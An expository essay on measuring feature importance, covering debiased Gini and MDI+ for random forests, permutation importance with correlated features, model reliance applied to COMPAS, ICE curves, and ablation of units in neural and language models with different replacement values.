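Nembrini and colleagues kept the ordinary trees and corrected their Gini importance. They built on an earlier method by Sandri and Zuccolotto, who gave each feature a shuffled copy. The copy has the same values as the original but no relation to the outcome, so its gain comes only from bias. Subtracting it from the original's gain leaves the part due to a real relation. Sandri and Zuccolotto repeated this with up to 300 forests, each with twice the usual number of features, but Nembrini and colleagues need only one forest. At each split, the algorithm can draw originals or copies as candidates, and it subtracts the copies' gains from the originals' scores. In their simulations, the corrected score had no bias toward features with many categories and took barely longer to compute than ordinary Gini importance. It is available in the R package ranger.

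*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* instead computes the gain on out-of-bag cases. The method uses a link between gain and Saabas's local contributions:

gain of feature k = average over all cases of (contribution of k × outcome)

In model B of the fever and cough example, cough's contributions are +25, +25, −25 and −25, and the outcomes are 90, 10, 0 and 0. The average product of contribution and outcome is (2,250 + 250) / 4 = 625, which is cough's gain. On training cases this average is never negative, because training selects splits to fit those outcomes. On out-of-bag cases, a useless feature's contributions are unrelated to the outcomes, so the products average to about zero. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (Sun, 2022) extended the method to boosted trees.

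*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) compared several repairs in a deliberately difficult test. The data had 1,000 cases and 50 features with between 2 and 51 values, and the five relevant features were always among the ten with the fewest values. With ordinary Gini importance, a relevant feature scored higher than a useless one only 10 percent of the time, much worse than a random ranking. The figure was 65 percent for permutation importance and 68 percent for the score with shuffled copies. The best score, which combined training and out-of-bag cases and corrected for small samples, reached 92 percent.

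*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) proves that a feature's gain, divided by the total variance, is the share of variance explained by predictions that use only the splits on that feature. In model B, the split on cough alone predicts 50 for patients with a cough and 0 for the others. These predictions explain 625 of the total variance of 1,425, or 44 percent. Ordinary gain measures this share on the training data, where a model can appear accurate by memorizing noise.

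Their replacement, MDI+, rewrites each tree as a linear model whose inputs are the tree's splits, and adds the original features as inputs. It then refits the coefficients with a penalty on large values, which limits how closely the model can follow noise. To score a feature, it predicts each case using only the inputs that come from that feature, with coefficients estimated without that case. The score measures how well these predictions match the outcomes.

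Agarwal and colleagues tested MDI+ on five features much like those Strobl and colleagues used. Only the two-category feature was informative. MDI+ identified it, but so did every other method except ordinary Gini importance. The test was also easier than the original because they used scikit-learn, which treats categories as ordered numbers, so a feature with 20 categories allows 19 splits instead of 524,287.

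Better evidence for MDI+ comes from their study of how 472 cancer cell lines responded to 24 drugs, with 5,000 genes as features. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+'s ten highest-ranked genes changed less than the other methods' did when the researchers trained on different random parts of the data. MDI+ ranked MDM2, a gene known to predict response to the drug Nutlin-3, 17th, compared with 35th for Gini importance and 53rd for permutation importance.

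The problem persists in current software. In *ShadowVIMP*, Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with one informative feature, using a ranger option that sorts the categories by their outcomes before the forest grows. Sorting reduces the number of possible splits. But it uses the outcomes of all cases, including those later out-of-bag, so even permutation importance becomes too high for useless features with many categories.

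This affects Boruta, a popular feature selection method, which checks whether a feature scores higher than the best shuffled copy of any feature. The best copy often comes from the feature with 20 categories, and Boruta found the informative feature in only 47 of 100 datasets. Müller and colleagues proposed comparing each feature with its own shuffled copies instead, and this method found the informative feature in 96.

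### A fair global score is still global

These repairs make the ranking of features fairer, but the ranking is still global. In the strongest version of the second study by Strobl and colleagues, the informative feature would raise an ideal model's prediction by 20 percentage points for one category and lower it by 20 for the other. An unbiased global score would give the feature the same importance in both cases.

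A feature with a corrected score of zero can still affect a particular prediction. Loecher trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and an irrelevant passenger number. Permutation importance correctly showed that the number was useless for predicting survival. But both Saabas's method and SHAP gave it sizable contributions for individual passengers.

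Loecher regards these contributions as a bias in the local methods, and they would mislead a historian studying why people survived. But the forest did split on the passenger number, and those splits changed its predictions, so a contribution of zero would misdescribe the model. Loecher removed the number's false importance by multiplying each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's outcome before averaging. This corrects only the average, where positive and negative errors cancel, and leaves each passenger's SHAP values unchanged.

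### Local MDI+

Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, developed a version of MDI+ for single cases. For each tree, it works as follows:

1. Turn every split into a new input, with one value for cases that go left, another for cases that go right, and zero for cases that never reach the split. Add the original features that the tree splits on.
2. Fit a linear model to the recorded outcomes with these inputs, using all cases and a penalty on large coefficients.
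3. For the case in question, multiply each input by its coefficient, and add up the products that come from the same feature.

A feature's local score is its average over all the trees. Without the penalty and the original features, the method gives Saabas's contributions. In model B, the input for the cough split is +1 with a cough and −1 without. The input for the useful fever split is 0 if the patient has no cough; otherwise it is +1 with a fever and −1 without. The fitted coefficients are 25 and 40, so a patient with both symptoms gets 25 for cough and 40 for fever, as with Saabas's method. Local MDI+ therefore starts from contributions that depend on the order of the splits, although averaging over many trees reduces this dependence.

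On 12 real datasets, Liang and colleagues compared Local MDI+ with three other local methods: Local MDI, which follows the reductions in impurity along a case's path; LIME, which makes random changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions; and Tree SHAP. In each training case, they kept the 10 percent of features with the highest local scores and replaced the others with their averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered cases and ranked the methods by how well it predicted unchanged test cases. Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25, followed by LIME with 2.17, Tree SHAP with 2.83 and Local MDI with 3.75.

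Its top features also changed the least across forests retrained with different random seeds. In a simulation where relevant features were almost identical to some useless ones, it was the only method that still ranked the relevant ones highest. The simulations varied the noise, the sample size and the correlation between features, but not the number of categories, so they do not directly test the bias that Strobl and colleagues found.

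Methods do well on the retraining test when they find features that predict the outcome. A method that correctly reported that the Titanic forest uses passenger numbers would do worse. Local MDI+ has an advantage on this test because its linear models are fitted to the recorded outcomes rather than the forest's predictions. Its scores therefore explain a refitted model, which can give a different prediction from the forest for the same person.

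## Shuffling one column: permutation importance when features are correlated

Permutation importance scored useless features fairly in the noise simulation, where the features were unrelated to each other. Correlated features are harder to score fairly, because shuffling one breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome.

Leo Breiman introduced the measure for random forests in 2001. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, describe his procedure for forests that predict a category:

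1. For each tree, find the share of its out-of-bag cases that it predicts correctly.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among these cases, leave everything else in place, and find the share again.
3. Subtract the second share from the first, and average the differences over all trees.

The same idea works for any model f and any measure of error L:

importance of j = (1/N) Σ [ L(y_i, f(x_i with feature j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

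where the sum runs over N cases with features x_i and outcomes y_i. Even the method's critics Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, grant that it is cheap, has no settings to tune and is easy to explain.

Model B of the fever and cough example makes no errors before shuffling. Shuffling fever gives half of the patients a wrong value, but this changes the prediction only for those with a cough, by 80. The mean squared error therefore rises to 1/2 × 1/2 × 80² = 1,600, which is fever's score. A wrong value for cough changes the prediction by 90 for patients with a fever and by 10 for the others, so cough scores 2,050. In model A, both symptoms score 1,600. Permutation importance therefore reflects cough's greater influence in model B, while split count and gain do not.

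Each score is twice the variance that the symptom accounts for, including the whole interaction, which is 2 × (400 + 400) for fever and 2 × (625 + 400) for cough. The variance is doubled because shuffling replaces one random value with another, and the squared difference between two random values is on average twice their variance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for any perfectly accurate model with independent features. Since both scores include the full interaction, their sum isn't meaningful. But a feature that matters only in combination with others still gets a high score, which is useful in genetics, where some markers have an effect only alongside others.

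Some software also divides the score by its standard error. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) advise against this in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. The divided score grows with the number of trees, and it favored correlated features even when no feature was related to the outcome. The undivided score had almost no such bias.

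### Model reliance across equally good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the score as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

model reliance = error with the feature's values switched between cases / original error

A value of 1 means the error doesn't change, and a value of 2 means it doubles. Breiman shuffles the column once, so his result depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues instead combine every case with the feature value of every other case and average the errors.

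They also address the problem that two equally accurate models can rely on different features. They choose a reference model and a tolerance, consider all models of a given type whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance, and report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. An analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy if even the highest value is close to 1. If even the lowest is large, all of these models rely heavily on the feature.

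They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Since they could not inspect the program, they trained models to predict its violent recidivism scores, rather than whether people actually reoffended, for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The tolerance was about 10 percent of the error.

| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over similarly accurate models |
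|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the error of any of these models by at most 56 percent. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, directly or through related information missing from the data. The analysis also can't separate race from prior convictions. Arrest rates differ between racial groups, so the number of priors carries some information about race, and shuffling the race column leaves that information in place.

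### Ten features with known coefficients

To find out what correlation does to the scores, Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the right answer:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise was small. All features were independent except x1 and x2, which had a correlation of 0.9 in one version of the test and 0 in the other. In a linear model, a feature's expected permutation score is 2 × coefficient² × variance, regardless of its correlation with other features. Each feature has a variance of 1/12, so x1 to x5 should all score 0.167.

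They generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases and trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on each. Without correlation, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three types of model. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the rankings for the forests and networks put x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5. They often put the pair above x9 too, although x9's coefficient is 20 percent larger.

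More data only partly corrected the rankings. In another version, x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below x3, x4 and x5. Weak correlations pushed them too high in small datasets but not in larger ones. With strong correlations, their average rank improved as the data grew but was still too high at 5,000 cases.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the main test and got a different result for neural networks. Plain shuffling inflated the scores of x1 and x2 only in the random forest. The networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01, the same as the variance of the noise, while the forest's was 0.12. The networks had therefore learned the true function almost perfectly where there were data, and they probably stayed close to it elsewhere. This means correlation alone does not inflate the scores. The inflation also depends on what the model predicts for combinations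 of features outside the training data.

### Predictions where there are no data

When x1 and x2 have a strong positive correlation, the cases lie close to the diagonal on a plot of the two features. Shuffling x2 spreads them over the whole square, including the corners where one feature is high and the other is low. The training data has few or no cases there, so the model has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

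A simpler simulation shows how this gives importance to an irrelevant feature. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The forest's predictions correctly depended almost only on x1 among the real cases, but they also depended on x2 in the empty corners.

Suppose a case has a value of 0.9 on both features and shuffling changes x2 to 0.1. The correct prediction is still 0.9. Some trees put the new point in a leaf with cases that are high on both features and predict about 0.9. But x2 is a good substitute for x1 in the real data, so other trees have split on x2. They put the point with cases that are low on both features and predict about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees do this, the forest predicts 0.7. The resulting increase in error raises the permutation importance of x2.

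Neural networks extrapolated less consistently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data, and the networks' predictions differed much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. A correlated feature's importance score can therefore depend on which of several equally accurate networks the analyst happens to have.

The errors can be very large in real data. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house values, in thousands of dollars, using a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features. It explained about 92 percent of the variance in the test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values was 84, so if the features were independent, the increase for an accurate model could not be much above 2 × 84 = 168. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.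 Its predictions are averages of recorded house values, so they stay within the range of those values, whereas a regression with interactions can predict values far outside it.

*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether this has happened to a particular score. In its simulations, plain shuffling gave much higher scores than a more restricted shuffle when features depended on each other, and similar scores when they were independent.

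### Different remedies answer different questions

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in other respects. Strobl and colleagues explain why with an example in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the relation disappears among patients who are equally ill. Complications therefore add little to a prediction of deaths once the severity of illness is known. A plain shuffle can still give complications a high score because it also breaks their relation to severity.

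Their method, conditional permutation, works on each tree separately. It divides the cases into a grid using the tree's split points for the features correlated with feature j, then shuffles j only within each cell. They tested it on twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Two of these four had coefficients of 5, and two independent features had coefficients of −5. Plain shuffling scored the correlated pair far higher than the independent pair. Conditional permutation scored the two pairs almost equally, but still somewhat overrated the other two correlated features, whose coefficients were 2 and 0.

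A strict version of Strobl and colleagues' method would not give equal scores, though they regard equal scores as correct because the coefficients are equally large. Once the other three correlated features are known, each feature in the group has only about 13 percent of its variance left to shuffle, so its score should be about 13 percent of that of an independent feature with an equally large coefficient. The scores came out nearly equal because the grid cells were too coarse to hold the other features fixed.

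Another remedy is LOCO, which trains a new model without the feature. Lei and colleagues introduced it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) as the extra error at a new case when the model has to do without one feature. They wanted to draw statistical conclusions about a feature without assuming, for instance, that the true relation is linear. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the average version:

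LOCO of j = average of [ L(y, prediction of the model trained without j) − L(y, prediction of the full model) ]

Up to scaling, this measure is a general form of R², the share of variance explained in ordinary regression. Neither model has to predict for impossible combinations of feature values. The disadvantage is having to train another model for every feature.

Borgonovo and colleagues keep the trained model but restrict the shuffle without using a grid. They first convert each feature to a scale on which its values follow a bell curve. Then they predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the part the prediction misses, and convert the result back to the original scale. Fisher and colleagues had proposed shuffling such remainders, but without the conversion some of the new points still fell outside the range of the data. With the conversion, the new cases provably follow the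 same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between features takes the form of a Gaussian copula, as it does in the ten-feature test.

In that test, Borgonovo and colleagues estimated the correct score under restricted shuffling as 0.033 for x1 and x2, and 0.176 for x3, x4 and x5. The scores from the linear model and the neural network were close to these values, while the forest's varied more. Under restricted shuffling, the correlated features x1 and x2 rank below x7, which has half their coefficient. Hooker and Mentch likewise found that conditional shuffling, LOCO and retraining on a shuffled feature all lowered the ranks of x1 and x2.

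For a model that has learned the coefficients exactly, the formulas give these scores:

| Method | Question it answers | x1 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | How much does this model depend on the feature? | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Shuffling among similar cases | How much does this model depend on what the other features don't already reveal? | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| LOCO | How much worse would a new model be without the feature? | 0.02 | 0.08 |

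LOCO gives about half the score of conditional shuffling because the new model replaces the missing feature with the best estimate of it, while shuffling inserts a random value.

Leaving out either x1 or x2 raises the mean squared error by about 0.02, because the other one largely replaces it. Leaving out both raises it by about 0.32, more than the 0.19 for x10, the feature with the largest coefficient, so a low score for x1 does not mean that a company can stop collecting both x1 and x2. For this reason, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together as well as separately. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that LOCO extends easily to several features.

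The choice of method also matters with real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's method but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest, so the other features must contain most of its information. An analyst who used Breiman's scores to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, the more useful feature.

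The accuracy of restricted shuffling depends on how well it models the dependence between features. In the Boston regression, the method of Borgonovo and colleagues lowered the score for large-lot zoning from 220 to 0.72. When they used knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, the score was 54. In theory the two methods estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them was far off.

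### The case for plain shuffling

Plain shuffling measures how much the existing model relies on a column. Suppose a model uses only height in centimeters, and the dataset also records height in inches. Among people with the same height in inches, height in centimeters hardly varies, so conditional shuffling gives it a score of about zero. A new model trained without height in centimeters would use inches instead, so the LOCO score for centimeters is also about zero. Only plain shuffling shows that every prediction of the original model depends on height in centimeters.

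Fisher and colleagues similarly point out that LOCO, which involves retraining, compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature. Fisher and colleagues suggest using model reliance to find features that need precise measurement and situations in which a model might fail. If a thermometer breaks and returns random readings, a model will actually receive a January date with a July temperature. Plain shuffling estimates how much the model's error would increase, including the increase from extrapolation.

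High scores for correlated features can also be useful. When Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the simulation with twelve features, the correlated feature with a coefficient of 0 had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, compared with only −0.36 for an independent feature with a coefficient of −5. Someone who could measure just one of them would predict better with the first. In genetic studies, high scores for several neighboring markers can help researchers find the region that contains the variant responsible. Nicodemus and colleagues therefore argue that whether the higher scores are a bias depends on the application, though they warn that such scores can also produce false leads.

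This defense is convincing for auditing a fixed model but much weaker for research about the world. A forest's inflated score for x2 correctly measures how that forest behaves on shuffled data. But that behavior has no practical consequences if the shuffled combinations never occur in use, and it doesn't show whether x2 affects the outcome.

### From the average to one case

Like other global scores, permutation importance does not show whose predictions changed or in which direction, even when features are independent. In model B, shuffling fever raises the squared error by an average of 3,200 for each patient with a cough and by 0 for each patient without one. The score is the average over all patients, 1,600, which does not match the increase for any of them. A wrong value for fever lowers the prediction by 80 for the patient with both symptoms and raises it by 80 for the patient with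 only a cough.

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows direction but is still an average. It sets a feature to the same value for every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

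ICE curve of case i = f(x_i with feature j set to v), for each value v

partial dependence at v = average of all ICE curves at v

In one simulation, the outcome included the term −5·x2 when x3 was negative and +5·x2 otherwise, with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence plot for x2 was nearly flat because the rising and falling curves canceled out when averaged. Plain shuffling would detect the feature, since its score for the true function is 2 × 5² × 1/3, or about 17. But only the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show that raising x2 increases the prediction for half of the cases and decreases it for the other half.

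Goldstein and colleagues modeled the depression scores of 156 people in a clinical trial after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the model predicted no difference between the treatments, but the ICE curves showed that switching from therapy to the drug changed individual predictions by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married people and with the drug for unmarried people.

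To check whether such a pattern was just noise, they generated 19 similar plots from data in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone. The real plot was clearly recognizable among them. This is evidence that the effect differs between people, but it does not confirm the prediction for any one person.

An ICE curve shows how one prediction changes as one feature changes, but it doesn't divide the prediction among the features. For the patient with both symptoms in model B, removing the fever lowers the prediction by 80 and removing the cough lowers it by 90. These drops add up to 170, but the prediction is only 90.

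ICE curves also extrapolate, because they hold the other features fixed while one feature moves through its whole range. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which x1 and x2 were never both positive. For cases with a positive x2, the forest's curves kept rising as x1 increased above zero, even though it had no data there. They found a similar problem in a neural network trained on the quality ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH rose and then began to rise, but the data contained no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where the prediction rose.

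Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's real value with a dot on its curve, which shows where the dots stop. Hooker and Mentch draw the curve as a solid line only where the combination of feature values is plausible. This requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is easy in a simulation but difficult with many real features. Averaging only the solid parts doesn't give a reliable partial dependence plot, because different cases contribute at different values of x1, so changes due to x2 can look like effects of x1.

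Shapley values for a single prediction have the same problem when their calculation ignores correlations, because the calculation combines some of the case's own values with values from other cases. In the Boston regression, which predicts house values in thousands of dollars, house 63 had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0. Borgonovo and colleagues found that its property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that figure was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars.

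## Zeroing the units of a network: a rule, an exception and the meaning of zero

An analyst can also remove a part from inside a model and see what changes. A neural network consists of many simple calculators called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a function that keeps the result within a fixed range, often −1 to 1. The result, called the unit's activity, goes to the next layer of units. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what the hidden units, those between the inputs and the output, will do. To find out whether a hidden unit matters, engineers often ablate it by fixing its activity at zero.

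### Relevance as the cost of removal

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as

relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i

where the error is the total over the training set. They wanted to remove the least relevant units one by one until they had a "skeleton" network, small enough to describe as a simple rule.

A method that needs less computation would be to look at a unit's outgoing weights, since large weights suggest a large influence. Mozer and Smolensky give several reasons why this can mislead. The effects of different connections can cancel out. A receiving unit may already be so close to the end of its range that more input hardly changes its output, or its own outgoing connections may be weak. And if a unit's activity is nearly constant, a fixed number added to the next layer could replace it.

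They demonstrated the difference on a task with four inputs and ten training patterns. Input A always matched the correct output, so a network could ignore the others. The figures are averages over 100 networks with different random starting weights:

| Input | Correlation with the output | Weight | Relevance by removal | Relevance by shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 5.36 | 0.46 |
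| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | under 0.1 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

A always decides whether the weighted sum is positive or negative, because it shifts the sum by 3.15, while B, C and D together can shift it by at most 2.07 in either direction. Relevance shows this, but the weights follow the correlations and so make B seem to matter more than a third as much as A.

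The last column comes from a shortcut. Exact removal requires running the whole training set again for every unit, which means a billion runs for 1,000 units and a million cases. Mozer and Smolensky instead imagined a dial α on each unit, which multiplies its activity by 1 in normal use and by 0 after removal. The relevance is then approximately

error at α = 0 − error at α = 1 ≈ −∂E/∂α, measured at α = 1

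They measured how fast the error E begins to rise as the dial turns down, and assumed that it keeps rising at that rate until the dial reaches zero. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, can calculate this rate for all units in a single backward pass. The rate fluctuated during training, so they used a running average.

The shortcut gives A a relevance of 0.46 instead of 5.36, probably because slightly weakening A hardly changes outputs that are already close to their targets. This was good enough for trimming, which only requires the right order. In another test, a network had to distinguish eastbound from westbound trains by seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. The procedure reduced the inputs to one of these pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would be expected to do so in 9.5 percent of runs.

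### The rule and the exception

Another of their networks shows what such a score leaves out. It has four inputs that can be on or off, and its output should be on when two of them, A and B, are both on or when all four are off. Of the 16 possible input patterns, four satisfy the rule "A and B", one is the exception, and the other 11 should give "off". With two hidden units, training produces one unit for the rule and one for the exception.

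Over 100 runs, the shortcut gave the rule unit an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. This global ranking is correct, because the rule alone gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 inputs. Mozer and Smolensky would remove the exception unit first. They argue that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right 95 percent of the time to a complex one that is always right.

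For the sixteenth input, however, the ranking is the wrong way round. A simplified version of the network makes this easy to calculate. Suppose each hidden unit has an activity of +1 when its condition holds and −1 otherwise, and the output is on when the sum

s = rule unit + exception unit + 0.9

is positive. The sum is 0.9 for the four rule cases and for the exception, and −1.1 for the other 11 inputs, so all 16 answers are right. If the inputs are equally common, the rule unit's average activity is −0.5 and the exception unit's is −0.875. Since s is a plain sum, each unit's local contribution is its activity minus its average:

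| Input | Contribution of the rule unit | Contribution of the exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on (4 cases) | +1.5 | −0.125 |
| All off (1 case) | −0.5 | +1.875 |
| Any other (11 cases) | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Average of the squares | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The bottom row is a global score, which rates the rule unit about three times as important as the exception unit. But when all inputs are off, the exception unit alone turns the output on, while the rule unit pushes toward the wrong answer. Averaging over the dataset hides this, as it did for the rare feature in the linear model, because the exception unit behaves almost the same way across the other 15 cases.

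Mozer and Smolensky also found that the shortcut can reverse the global ranking: when they used squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error, and the network always learned the exception last. If the remaining error is 0.01 for each ordinary case and 0.2 for the exception, the exception counts 20 times as much as any ordinary case, and more than all 15 together. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this by calculating relevance from the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the output approaches its target. The reversed ranking would be no better as a local explanation, because it puts the exception unit first for every input, including the 15 that the network can get right without that unit.

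Something similar may happen in current language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five of them on six tasks, such as addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10 percent of the model's neurons, or units, that they estimated mattered most. Neurons shared by at least half of these lists typically made up only 3.9 percent of each list. On most tasks, zeroing the shared neurons still did much more harm than zeroing random ones, so they were important to the task but were a small part of what mattered for any one example.

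The lists were much more alike for larger parts of the model. These were whole blocks of neurons and attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Shared parts typically made up 88.6 percent of an example's list. Some of the variation between examples could be noise in the estimates, since two ways of scoring the larger parts for the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36.

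### Zero is a value too

Activities in Mozer and Smolensky's networks range from −1 to 1, so a unit at zero is halfway between "on" and "off". In the simplified network, no hidden unit has an activity of zero in normal use. Setting the exception unit to zero makes the sum for the all-off input −1 + 0 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the network gets this case wrong and the other 15 right, as expected.

If the constant is 1.1 instead of 0.9, the intact network still gives the same 16 answers. But with the exception unit set to zero, the sum is +0.1 for every input that doesn't satisfy the rule. The 11 inputs that should give "off" now give "on". The exception still gives the correct answer, although it was the only case the unit was needed for.

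| Replacement value | Unit removed | Wrong answers with constant 0.9 | Wrong answers with constant 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Exception | 1 | 11 |
| Zero | Rule | 4 | 11 |
| The unit's average | Exception | 1 | 1 |
| The unit's average | Rule | 4 | 4 |
| −1 ("condition not met") | Exception | 1 | 1 |
| −1 ("condition not met") | Rule | 4 | 4 |

The average works here because both units are usually off, so their averages are well below zero. It would not help with a unit that is on half the time, because that unit's average is zero.

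Zeroing a unit and replacing its activity with its average also treat constant activity differently. A unit's activity is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, points out that zeroing removes both parts, while replacing the activity with its average removes only the deviation. Suppose a unit always has an activity of 0.9. Zeroing it can ruin the network, even though Mozer and Smolensky themselves noted that a constant could do its job. Replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the unit gets zero importance. That is the right result for explaining why the network gave this answer rather than another, because the unit does the same for every input. An engineer who plans to delete the unit needs the result from zeroing.

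### What to put in a unit's place

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. "Deletion" removes information about the input that the model was using, and only this damage measures what the replaced part contributed. "Spoofing" adds false information, so the model treats the input like a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Such a combination is the internal counterpart of the extrapolation that shuffling causes.

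Researchers commonly use these replacements:

- Zero.
- The average activity over the examples of a task.
- A resampled activity, which comes from a random other example.
- A counterfactual activity, which comes from a carefully matched example with a different answer.

Li and Janson added an optimal constant, the value that does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimizes the average of L(prediction with the part set to a, original prediction)

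Li and Janson find the optimal constant by starting from the average and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss L. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. They therefore attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

They compared the replacements in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". They removed one attention head or block of neurons at a time.

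| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this replacement's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, zeroing did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Zeroing's ranking of the parts was also the least similar to the ranking from counterfactual replacement, so zeroing distorts the ranking as well as exaggerating the scores.

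The choice of replacement also matters when researchers test a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that is supposed to perform a task by itself. They do this by ablating everything else. Earlier researchers had traced a circuit for the Mary and John sentences by hand. With average, resampled or counterfactual replacement, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and about 85 percent less damage than the hand-made one. With the optimal constant, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less damage. Li and Janson conclude that, under the other replacements, spoofing by the parts outside the hand-made circuit had increased its measured damage. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the hand-made circuit was nearly right.

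The optimal constant only makes sense for a set of examples, which limits its use in explaining single predictions. For one input, the least damaging value is the activity the part already has, so every part would get a score of zero. An analyst can fit the constant on many examples and then measure its effect on one of them, but the result depends on which examples were used. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, fits a separate constant for each part of the model on each task.

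### More recent comparisons

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) seem to show that the replacement value rarely matters. In seven language models, they found the 1 percent of units most sensitive to each of 67 grammatical patterns, then set these units to zero or to an average. The accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or more in five of the models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

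But they used a single average over all the units in all layers, rather than a separate one for each unit. In the five models with high correlations, this average was within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two experiments were practically the same. In GPT-2, where the average was often clearly different from zero, the results differed too. The comparison with random units also depended on the replacement. Across all seven models, ablating random units lowered accuracy by 1.7 points with zeros and by 5.8 with the average.

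*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that replacing units with zeros and with averages can produce similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the five attention heads most important for school math problems lowered performance by 40.6 percent, and replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36.3 percent. This difference is smaller than the variation between random samples of the problems. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6 percent.

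The size of the damage varied much more when Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, added counterfactual replacement. They wrote pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated what would happen if it had its activity from the other problem:

estimated change = (replacement activity − original activity) × slope of the output

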